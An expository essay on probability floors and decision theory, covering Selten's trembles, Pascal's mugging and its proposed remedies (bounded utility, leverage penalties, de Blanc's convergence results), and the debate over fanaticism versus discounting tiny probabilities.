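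Suppose the first layer gives heads and tails a probability of ½ each, and the second gives a probability of 1 to the coin landing on its edge. Under the first layer, a bet that loses $1 if the coin lands on its edge and otherwise pays nothing has the same expected value as not betting. The decision-maker then uses the second layer to break the tie and declines the bet, as the betting argument for regularity requires. If the coin lands on its edge, the decision-maker discards the first layer, which gave that outcome a probability of 0, and continues with the second.

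However, a possible disaster in a later layer cannot outweigh even a small advantage in the first. A bet that pays one cent on heads and costs a million dollars if the coin lands on its edge has a first-layer expected value of half a cent, so the decision-maker accepts it, and would do so however large the loss. A layered system can therefore recognise every outcome as possible while ignoring the worst of them in almost every decision. For Easwaran, whether such a system satisfies regularity is mostly a question of terminology, since a second-layer outcome can be described as having either an infinitesimal probability or a probability of zero.

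### Selten's trembles

Game theorists have used positive minimum probabilities for a different purpose. In an equilibrium, each player's plan is a best response to the other players' plans, but a plan may include threats that the player never expects to carry out. Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the existing firm gets 2. If it enters, the existing firm can start a price war, in which both lose 1, or share the market, in which case both gain 1. It is an equilibrium for the company to stay out and the existing firm to plan a price war, because entry then has a probability of zero and the existing firm's threat doesn't reduce its payoff.

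In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a test for such cases. Every move gets a small minimum probability, as if players sometimes made mistakes, which game theorists now call trembles. Let the minimum be ε for each move. If the newcomer plans to stay out, the existing firm's expected value is

2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε

if it plans a price war, and

2(1 − ε) + ε = 2 − ε

if it plans to share. Sharing is better for any positive ε, so the firm starts a price war only as often as the minimum requires. The newcomer then expects 1 − 2ε from entering, which is more than 0 for any ε below a half. Selten then let the minimum fall to zero and kept only the equilibria that such games approach. Here that leaves entry and sharing, and the empty threat disappears.

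In this game the size of the minimum does not matter, much as almost any positive prior is enough for learning. It can matter when a player must respond to a mistake without knowing which of several occurred. Suppose response L is worth 1 after mistake A and nothing after mistake B, while response R is worth nothing after A and 3 after B. R is better if the mistakes are equally probable, but L is better if A is a hundred times as probable as B, and that ratio can hold while both probabilities fall to zero. An equilibrium passes Selten's test if it survives just one way of shrinking the minimums, which can differ between moves, so either response can pass. A uniform floor would always lead to R, even if there were good evidence that A was far more common.

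## Pascal's mugging: small probabilities multiplied by unlimited stakes

The size of the minimum probability matters a great deal when another person can choose the payoff, though it does not matter in Selten's market-entry game. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a mugger chooses the payoff. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile, but the mugger's threats and promises are finite.

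### Five dollars and a wallet

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. One arrow stands for an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents that many threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

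Most people would laugh and walk away. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that strictly calculated expected values. If it gave the threat even a tiny probability, the number of lives could outweigh everything else in the calculation, including the fate of the Earth. He wondered whether he himself discounted very small probabilities.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal places no limit on the value of happy days and considers 2,000 twice as good as 1,000. The mugger asks how likely he is to have magic powers and keep his promises, and Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 10¹⁸ extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

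The mugger asks for the probability before he names the reward. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a gang that does the same. Whatever positive probability their victim states, they can promise a finite reward large enough to outweigh it.

### What a floor of one in a trillion would cost

Suppose an agent gives the threatened harm a probability of *f* if it refuses and zero if it pays. If paying costs *c* and the harm would be a loss of *S*, the agent pays when

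*f* × *S* > *c*, or *S* > *c*/*f*.

With a probability floor of 10⁻¹², Bostrom's Pascal would give up his wallet for any promise of more than a trillion happy days. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent willing to spend up to $5,000 to save a life would value the $5 the stranger demands at a thousandth of a life. With the same floor, it would pay if the stranger threatened more than a billion people.

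| Floor | Threat above which the agent pays $5 |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 people |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 billion people |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10²⁷ people |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁷ people |

If the floor is divided by ten, the stranger can offset the change by threatening ten times as many people. The stranger can also demand more money. At a floor of one in a trillion, a threat against 200 trillion people would justify paying $1 million.

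This calculation assumes that paying removes the danger completely. A floor on every outcome would rule out that assumption, because it would also assign a minimum probability to the deaths occurring after payment.

### A prior with a floor built in

An agent can have a floor even if nobody deliberately sets one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. In the usual version, a hypothesis whose shortest program is *K* bits long has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 bits. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) use these weights for AIXI, a theoretical model of a general agent that Hutter introduced in 2000.

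These weights give every computable hypothesis, however absurd it seems, a minimum probability, and this floor shrinks along the infinite list of hypotheses.

A program's length puts no practical limit on the size of the number it can output. Writing out 3↑↑↑3 in ordinary digits would take far more material than the observable universe contains, but a short program could compute it with enough time and memory, and the universal prior does not penalize programs for using either. If the mugger's whole story takes 1,000 bits to specify, its prior probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that makes almost no difference to its size.

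Smaller promises overcome the universal prior less easily. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) objected to Bostrom's figures because he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10¹⁸. Even for 10¹⁰⁰ lives, a sceptic can reply that the story takes more than 332 bits to specify, so its probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That reply fails for a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), because nobody could claim that the story needs 10¹⁰⁰ bits. The stake has to grow at least as fast as a double exponential to overcome the universal prior, whereas a stake of a billion people is enough to overcome a fixed floor of one in a trillion.

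### De Blanc's proofs

The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that this kind of prior causes trouble even when there is no mugger. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, represents the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and seen their outputs, and it wants the expected utility of an input it has not tried. The theorem has three conditions:

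- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the known outputs.
- Some computable rule assigns each program for such a function a positive number no higher than the function's probability.
- The absolute value of utility is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input does not converge. The second condition is a probability floor, which must be computable even if the probabilities themselves are not.

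The proof starts by numbering the programs and defining *B*(*j*) as the largest output that any program up to number *j* gives for the untried input, leaving out programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above *B* from some point on. If one did, adding a constant would put it above *B* everywhere. A program could then find its own number, *p*, and output the value of this higher function at *p*. That output would be greater than *B*(*p*), which is impossible because *B*(*p*) is by definition at least as large as the output of program *p*.

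De Blanc then turns the program that outputs *B*(*j*) into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces all the known outputs, and for the untried input it gives an output whose utility is at least *B*(*j*) in absolute value. A computer can carry out this conversion, so it can also compute a floor for the new hypothesis. Let *q*(*j*) be 1 divided by the lowest such floor for any program up to number *j*, rounded up. Since *q* is computable, *B*(*j*) is at least *q*(*j*) for infinitely many values of *j*. For each of these,

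|utility| × probability ≥ *B*(*j*)/*q*(*j*) ≥ 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge. This remains true if the floor falls faster, as long as it is still computable. Even a floor that halves with each program on the list, which de Blanc later uses as an example, gives the same result. For a computable utility function, expected utilities therefore converge only if utility is bounded.

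*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and receives perceptions. The agent's utility depends on its entire infinite sequence of perceptions, and it gives every computable environment a positive probability, again with a computable floor. If, for any level of utility, a program can find a finite continuation of the agent's perceptions so far that guarantees at least that much, then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility instead has no lower limit in the same sense, every policy's expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if it has neither limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Refusing the mugger and paying him are both such policies, so the agent has no basis for ranking one above the other.

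De Blanc's theorem assumes that an agent's utility depends only on its perceptions, which he called philosophically questionable. Such an agent is like a person who cares about seeing their family happy, whether or not the family is happy. The theorem does not cover other kinds of utility, although they may have the same problem.

It also does not cover utility functions that no program can bound from below in the required way. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but its expected value is finite, because a sequence with high utility needs a long program and so has a low probability. Few people would want an agent with such values.

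Another option is to consider fewer hypotheses, or to give less weight to those that need a lot of computing. In 2007, Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses for the computing time and memory they need, but doubted that needing more of either makes an explanation less likely. Such a penalty would favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

### A limit on utility

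De Blanc thought the simplest solution might be a bounded utility function. If no outcome can be worth more than *M*, an agent with a floor of *f* will pay at most *fM* to prevent or obtain it. With a floor of one in a trillion, the agent keeps its five dollars only if the bound is a billion lives or fewer. If the bound covered all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the agent would pay up to $40, and might pay again to the next mugger.

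*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an independent argument by the economist Robert Aumann for a limit on utility. If utility is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there is a prize so good that someone should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it.

The cost of a limit is that very large differences in outcome come to matter very little. Suppose that saving *N* lives has a value of

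*M*(1 − e^(−*N*/*M*)),

with *M* equal to 10 billion lives. The first 10 billion people saved are worth 6.3 billion units and the next 10 billion are worth 2.3 billion. The tenth group of 10 billion is worth only about 780,000, less than the first million people. A higher limit makes the agent care more about large numbers but also lets a mugger take more, and no observation can show where the limit should be.

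Bounded utility also does not guarantee that there is a best action. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at time *t*. The reward never exceeds 1, but waiting one step longer always increases it, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing. For their generalised version of AIXI, they require utility to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of the agent's history determines the utility almost exactly. In their setting, continuity also makes utility bounded.

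### One person deciding the fate of many

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. In Yudkowsky's development of the idea, very few people can each have sole control over the fate of *N* others, so a randomly chosen agent has at most roughly a 1/*N* chance of being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Multiplying the probability by the *N* lives at stake gives about one life whatever *N* is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

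The leverage penalty alone does not stop the agent from paying, because the agent still expects to save one life for five dollars, and could negotiate the price down to a penny. Summing the expected lives saved over every possible *N* would also give 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges. Yudkowsky therefore combined the penalty with the universal prior. If the story takes 100 bits to specify, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰/*N*, and paying saves an expected 10⁻³⁰ lives. He thought that the sum over all hypotheses should then converge. De Blanc's theorem would not apply, because dividing by numbers that grow faster than any computable function leaves the prior without a computable floor.

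The penalty can make a belief almost impossible to change. Yudkowsky imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex lives and then opens a burning hole in the sky as proof. An agent that started with odds of a googolplex to one against the offer being real would still be practically certain it was false, because a human brain could not receive strong enough evidence in a lifetime to overcome those odds. The same agent would have to reject a simple physical theory that fitted all the data if the theory implied humanity could one day create a googolplex people.

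The problem disappears when the stakes are the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that the 100 billion humans who have lived so far determine whether it does. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, far less than a person gets by looking around a room.

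Even with a googolplex lives at stake, the agent could act on seeing the burning sky. If that sight is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, Bayes' theorem raises the probability from 1/*N* to about 10⁹/*N*, and the expected benefit rises to a billion lives. The agent then pays because the evidence is strong, not because the promise is large. Yudkowsky remained uneasy about an agent that hands over five dollars while almost certain that it will do no good. He said that if the sky opened, he would conclude that his prior had been badly wrong and revise it.

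His mugger then uses the argument of *Infinite Certainty* against him, asking whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only once. He admits he could not. But if human error justified raising the probability of every statement, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Human error can therefore justify a higher probability for some hypotheses, but not for every hypothesis a speaker can invent.

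### Larger promises, smaller probabilities

The philosopher Peter Baumann also thought that the probability should fall as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way about money, giving a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would repay 100 livres but a much lower chance that he would repay 20,000. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object to this.

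The probability has to fall faster than the promise grows, as the table of expected gains shows.

| Days promised, *N* | Probability fixed at 10⁻¹² | Probability 1/*N* | Probability 1/*N*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.000001 days | 1 day | 0.000001 days |
| 10¹² | 1 day | 1 day | 10⁻¹² days |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹² days | 1 day | 10⁻²⁴ days |

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the online forum Less Wrong, objects that promises of magic differ from promises of money. A man with a little cash may be unable to pay a large sum, but one who can grant any number of happy days can grant 10²⁴ as easily as 10¹². The probability that he has unlimited powers and keeps every promise is a lower bound on the probability that he will keep this one. The probability can therefore fall to zero as the promise grows only if the agent gives that hypothesis a prior of zero, which violates Cromwell's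 rule.

The one exception is that the size of the promise can itself be evidence of dishonesty, since a swindler loses nothing by naming an enormous number. This lets the agent keep its wallet only if the chance that an honest magician would name *N* falls fast enough to offset the growth in *N*. A fixed floor on that chance would bring the problem back.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, presented a related solution in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011). He treats a claim about an action's value as an uncertain measurement, to be combined with a prior for how much good actions usually do. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of *X* has a standard error as large as *X* itself. The expected value is then

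*X*/(1 + *X*²),

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim makes the action less attractive.

This result depends on the bell curve, which gives a value above 40 a probability of less than 10⁻³⁴⁹. If the agent assigns even a one-in-10,000 chance to a distribution with heavier tails being correct, that distribution will account for nearly all the probability of very large values. The chance that the model is wrong then matters more than the probability calculated from it, as with a collider's safety report.

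Russell asks whether Pascal could protect himself by allowing for his own mistakes. In one example, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. The correct probability is therefore about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. Each mugger asks for a wallet worth one day and offers a reward that Pascal estimates is worth 1.5 days.

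If Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. At the correct probability, this offer is worth 0.75 days, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10⁻²⁰, the offer rises to 1.5 × 10²⁰ days, worth 7,500 days at the correct probability, and he should plan to accept. The correction makes him accept offers from the muggers who seem least honest. If Pascal tended to overestimate small probabilities, he should reduce his estimates further, but only by a finite factor, and a mugger can always increase the offer by a larger factor.

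### Harm from refusing and harm from paying

The most natural reply to the mugger is that paying could be just as dangerous. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause vast suffering in some outside world, yet nobody avoids typing it. Another reader answered that the mugger's words change the odds, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Others replied that someone with such an obvious motive to lie should not be trusted that way.

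Let *a* be the probability of the harm if the agent refuses and *b* the probability if it pays. The agent should pay when

(*a* − *b*) × *S* > *c*.

If *a* and *b* are exactly equal, they cancel out however large the stake is. Yudkowsky argued that exact equality is not credible, because the mugger's words would have to be precisely as likely from someone who would keep the promise as from someone who would do the opposite. Even a tiny difference matters when the stake is large enough. If *a* is 1.000001 × 10⁻³⁰ and *b* is 10⁻³⁰, a threat against 10⁴⁰ people makes refusing worse by an expected 10,000 lives.

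A floor that applies equally to both outcomes does not create this difference. A residual term cancels and leaves the existing difference unchanged, while clipping removes the difference if both probabilities are below the floor. With a floor of one in a trillion, *a* and *b* both become 10⁻¹², and the agent keeps its money however large the stake. Clipping protects the agent here by discarding information, but only until evidence lifts *a* above the floor. If *a* rises to two in a trillion while *b* stays at the floor, the agent again pays five dollars when the threat is against more than a billion people.

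The agent also has to consider both outcomes. Suppose a system adds an outcome to its list whenever someone mentions it, then applies the floor, which lets the speaker decide where the floor applies. After hearing the mugger, the system lists deaths caused by refusing but not deaths caused by paying, so *a* is *f* and *b* is zero.

### When a speaker can exploit a floor

A probability floor lets a speaker extract any sum from an agent that maximises expected value if the floor stays fixed as the claimed stake grows, raises the probability of the outcome the speaker names but not of its opposite, and applies to stakes without limit. The floor does not allow this if it falls at least as fast as *c*/*S*, if it applies equally to the harm from refusing and the harm from paying, or if utility has a limit no higher than *c*/*f*. The agent may still be exploitable for other reasons, such as a small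 difference between *a* and *b* in its original model.

A particular floor can also fail when the stakes are large but limited. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger cites research on human extinction instead of claiming magic powers. If the Earth remains habitable for a billion years and has a billion inhabitants on average, about ten quadrillion people could live in the future. If an agent's floor makes it assign a one-in-a-trillion chance that its money would save them all, it would expect to save 10,000 lives. At $5,000 a life, it would pay up to $50 million without any evidence that the money would help.

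Yudkowsky objected to calling every appeal to high stakes a Pascal's mugging, because a large stake does not show that the probability is small. If there is good evidence that a project would reduce extinction risk, its expected value does not depend on a floor. But an agent that relies on the floor would pay as much for a useless project as for one with a real one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

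The floor for operator errors in nuclear plants is also fixed, but analysts choose which accidents it covers, and the damage from an accident is limited. An outsider therefore cannot raise the estimated risk without limit by describing a worse accident. The residual term for a particle collider is more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, because it applies only to switching the machine on, and the stake grows if future generations count.

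## A dying person's tickets: whether tiny probabilities may be ignored

Pascal's mugger can exploit only people who act on very small probabilities, so one defence is to ignore such probabilities. This policy, called discounting small probabilities, is the opposite of a floor. But anyone who adopts it must at some point turn down a trade that looks very favourable.

### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a person on their deathbed to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

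| Trades made | Years on offer | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the expected years of life by 9.99 and seems well worth the slightly greater risk. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the person has exchanged a guaranteed year of life for almost no chance of surviving, and dies that night.

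The person has three options. They can accept every trade, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and is nearly the same as fanaticism. They can refuse one of the trades, which means that no increase in the payoff, however large, would make up for a tiny fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Or they can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This violates transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

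The argument does not depend on the particular numbers. If every slight fall in probability can be offset by a larger payoff, a finite number of such falls leads from certainty to any probability above zero. Transitivity then makes the final long shot better than the original sure thing.

Someone who gives up transitivity can lose money. Suppose the person prefers each ticket to the one before, but also prefers the first ticket to the last. After 50,000 trades, the devil can sell them their original ticket back for a fee and start again. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes such schemes, in which someone pays for a thing they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which choices they would face. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they think readers may fairly become more sympathetic to the idea after seeing the alternatives.

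### The cost of refusing and the cost of accepting

A person who refuses one of the devil's trades also has to refuse some that look even better. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. Someone modifies the mechanism so that, when triggered, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 per cent of cases and 999 in the rest. This seems a great improvement, since at worst it saves one life fewer. A thousand changes of this kind produce a mechanism that saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise nobody. If a timid theory holds that no number of lives at probability 0.099 is better than 1,000 lives at probability 0.1, it has to reject at least one of the thousand changes.

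Accepting every trade causes problems with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes. The St Petersburg gamble gives a ½ chance of 2 units of value, a ¼ chance of 4, an ⅛ chance of 8 and so on. Each term adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Every possible prize is finite, so the gamble is better than any prize it could give. Someone who held one such gamble and had just seen the result of another would always prefer the unresolved one, even though the two were equally good before either was resolved. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent faces a similar gamble even if it does not calculate expected values.

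A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. In another of their examples, a future civilisation has to divide its resources between building an excellent society and looking for a way to create infinite value, which is impossible. If its members are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search, even as they become increasingly certain that it will fail. They would stop only if they gave success a probability of exactly zero, which a floor on that outcome would prevent.

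It may not even help to believe that recklessness is wrong. Suppose an agent is unsure which theory of value is correct, treats this like any other uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and never goes against a preference that all the theories share. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that its utility function must be a weighted sum

*u* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ,

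where each *u*ᵢ is the utility function of one theory and every weight is positive. If any of the theories is reckless, its utility has no upper limit, so the sum has none either and the agent is reckless too. Cromwell's rule, applied to theories of value, would make this hard to avoid, because it forbids giving a reckless theory a probability of zero. An agent could escape by following only the theory it considers most likely to be true, but it would then ignore all the others, even in a choice that matters greatly to them and not at all to its favourite.

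### From Bernoulli to Monton

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000. He reasoned that a man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the day and does not worry about it. Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of the policy.

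Buffon's level would give the dying person little protection. They would accept the first 9,205 trades and refuse the next one, leaving them with a ticket that fails 9,999 times in 10,000. A higher level would end the trading sooner, but people who followed it would also ignore ordinary dangers. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) cites an experiment in which some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson takes such results as a warning not to trust intuitions about small probabilities, including the intuition that fanaticism is absurd.

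Smith's argument for discounting starts from the fact that nobody can calculate every probability exactly, so a decision rule must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that a person may ignore an outcome of probability zero. A tolerant version of that rule would let them ignore any outcome with a probability below some small ε.

Wilkinson replies that the new rule also needs a margin of error. If people may ignore probabilities below ε, that margin lets them ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities. He also points out that Smith's preferred version does not rule out fanaticism. In a gamble with finitely many outcomes, Smith would set the level below the probability of the least likely outcome. Every ticket has only two outcomes, so his rule would never let anyone ignore the chance that a ticket works.

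Monton bases his argument on the fact that people live only once. The usual defence of expected value is that it gives the best average over many gambles, but a lifetime may be too short for the average to matter. Someone who took one gamble a second for 80 years would take about 2.5 billion. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning, the chance of ever winning would be about 0.25 per cent.

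Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for choices about one's own life. But how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their long shots will succeed. This argument works only if the gambles are independent, and those in Wilkinson's main example are not. In that example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research that might allow infinitely many happy lives in the far future. The research can succeed only if the universe has a particular structure, which it probably lacks. If it lacks that structure, every donation to the research fails, however many people give.

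### Dividing outcomes and repeating risks

A rule for ignoring improbable outcomes depends on what counts as one outcome. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raise this objection, as do Beckstead and Thomas. They ask whether an even chance of ten happy years is one outcome or a huge number of slightly different lives, each with a negligible probability. If it is the latter, the rule treats that chance as worthless. If the number of years can be any real number between 0 and 1, each exact value has a probability of zero, so the rule would ignore them all.

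Splitting an outcome into several can raise its total probability under a floor, but under discounting it can remove the outcome from the analysis. An analyst who ignores anything below one in a million would count a catastrophe with a probability of three in a million in full, but would ignore it if it were divided into ten equally likely kinds.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with a method called tail discounting. The agent ranks the outcomes from worst to best, then sets aside the worst outcomes up to a total probability of ε and does the same with the best. It compares options by their expected value over the remaining outcomes and uses the extremes only to break ties. Relabelling the catastrophe no longer matters. If ε is one in a million, the agent sets aside a third of the three-in-a-million risk and counts the rest, whether the catastrophe appears as one outcome or ten.

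However, tail discounting keeps a sharp boundary. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below ε is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. The rule also allows some very long shots. If ε is 0.00001, then for any given sure thing, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough finite payoff is better. Beckstead and Thomas mention that a vague boundary might make the rule less arbitrary, since it is also vague which long shots are unreasonable.

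Yoaav Isaacs raised a different problem, which is that risks small enough to ignore can add up. Suppose a machine has a one-in-two-million chance of killing its user each time it is used. A user who ignores any chance below one in a million would never see a reason to stop, but after a million uses the chance that the machine will have killed them is 39 per cent.

The usual answer is to assess the whole series as one decision. A person who plans to use the machine a million times should compare the 39 per cent risk with the total benefit. But someone then has to decide which choices belong to the series and whether other people's choices count. Australia's quarantine agency faced a similar problem because an event with a negligible probability for one apple could happen many times a year.

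### Paying to avoid a later choice

Kosonen (2024) shows in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that discounting tiny probabilities violates two axioms of expected utility theory. Continuity requires, roughly, that a small enough change in probability never reverses a clear preference. But at the threshold below which probabilities are discounted, even the slightest change can reverse one. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than an equal chance of B, with everything else unchanged.

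For example, let A be a one-in-1,000 chance of $1 billion and B a guaranteed $10,000. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million and otherwise maximises expected money values A at $1 million, so it prefers A. Now suppose the agent will receive A or B only if an event with a probability of one in 10,000 happens. A then offers a one-in-10-million chance of the billion, which the agent ignores, while B offers a one-in-10,000 chance of $10,000, which it values at $1, so it now prefers B.

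A trader can exploit this. The agent starts with the chance of B, and the trader announces that if the event happens, the agent may exchange B for A. The agent foresees that it would accept, so it now holds a chance of A, which it considers worthless. The trader offers to withdraw the exchange for 50 cents, and the agent pays because it values the chance of B at $1. It could have kept B for free by declining the exchange later. An agent that counted every probability would value the chance of A at $100 and would be glad to have the option.

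The agent could avoid exploitation by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. It would keep its 50 cents and refuse the exchange if the event happened. But it would then be turning down something it values at $1 million for $10,000, only because the two had once seemed to rank the other way. Kosonen considers various ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the money pump for Independence makes discounting less plausible. Much of her argument also applies to other theories that violate Independence.

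### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any certain good is worse than some chance, however tiny, of a large enough finite good. Many of its defenders accept it only because it follows from maximising expected value. Wilkinson tries to support it with weaker assumptions.

One of his arguments starts with an agent that would not give up 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any larger number. If it would make a smaller sacrifice, such as giving up one life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving *N*, then multiplying both numbers of lives by 1,000 reverses its choice, although the two decisions have the same structure. If it would make no sacrifice, however small, then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and 1, as close together as one likes, such that no benefit at the lower probability is better than any benefit at the higher one. Discounting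 tiny probabilities has this second consequence, while a limit on utility leads to the reversal.

A critic can accept the reversal and say it is reasonable to be more cautious when more lives are at stake. Wilkinson answers that if an outcome's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it, each additional life is worth as much as the last. But a person might agree with him about how to value outcomes and still be cautious about gambles.

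His other arguments concern events that nobody can influence. It would be strange if the best way to spend a charitable donation depended on how happy people were in ancient Egypt. If history adds the same amount of value to every outcome of every option, it should not change the ranking of the options. Tail discounting meets this requirement when the amount is known, because adding a constant changes neither the probabilities nor the order of the outcomes, but it may not when the remote events are uncertain.

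Beckstead and Thomas give the general form of the problem. Suppose an agent discounts below one in a million, and there is a chance *p*, slightly under that level, that 1,000 people will live in another galaxy. The agent cannot affect this, but it can choose between two options:

- One creates 1,000 trillion lives here if the people in the other galaxy exist.
- The other creates 1,000 lives in different circumstances, which have a probability *q* less than a trillionth of *p*.

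Under the first option, the chance that anyone is added to the universe is still *p*, so the agent sets those outcomes aside. Under the second, that chance is *p* + *q*, which could be just above one in a million, so a small part of it counts. The agent therefore prefers the second option, which creates a trillion times fewer lives with less than a trillionth of the probability. If the other galaxy were certainly empty, the agent would set aside the gains from both options and use them only as a tie-breaker, which would favour the first.

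Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism often fail to rank gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more about remote events. This argument relies on the principle that a person who would prefer A to B whatever they learned should prefer A now, which sounds hard to deny.

Russell, who described the gang of muggers, replies that the principle in its general form is inconsistent with fanaticism. Suppose a fanatic is choosing between two independent St Petersburg gambles, A and B. Whatever they learned about the result of B, they would then prefer A, so the principle tells them to prefer A now. The same reasoning about the result of A tells them to prefer B. Russell finds a similar conflict in the argument from distant galaxies. A fanatic could apply the principle only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but would then have to explain why it holds only for those.

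Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, relies on different premises. He argues that the intuitions against fanaticism, taken in full generality, conflict with three principles: preferences must not be circular, they must satisfy a minimal dominance principle, and any outcome can be made better or worse. This conflict is a serious problem for anyone who wants to reject every fanatical trade, but the argument supports only a weak version of fanaticism, and even that requires more contentious premises.

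His earlier paper *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposed a rule that makes many such trades optional, replacing expected value with stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The devil's ten-year ticket gives a better chance of living ten years than the original, but a worse chance of living one. Neither dominates, so the rule permits the person to accept or refuse the trade. Taken alone, the rule would also permit people to turn down many ordinary gambles that are plainly worth taking. Tarsney answers that uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains makes the better option dominant in many ordinary cases, while leaving people free to refuse gambles that depend on extremely small probabilities.

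### A floor and an ignoring level in one system

The arguments for discounting are about how to act and Cromwell's rule is about what to believe, so a system can follow both. It can store a probability of at least *f* for every outcome on its list, and ignore stored probabilities below *t* when it chooses an action. It will ignore a listed outcome only if *t* is larger than *f*.

| Calculated probability | Used if *f* = 10⁻⁹ and *t* = 10⁻⁶ | Used if *f* = 10⁻⁵ and *t* = 10⁻⁶ |
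|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
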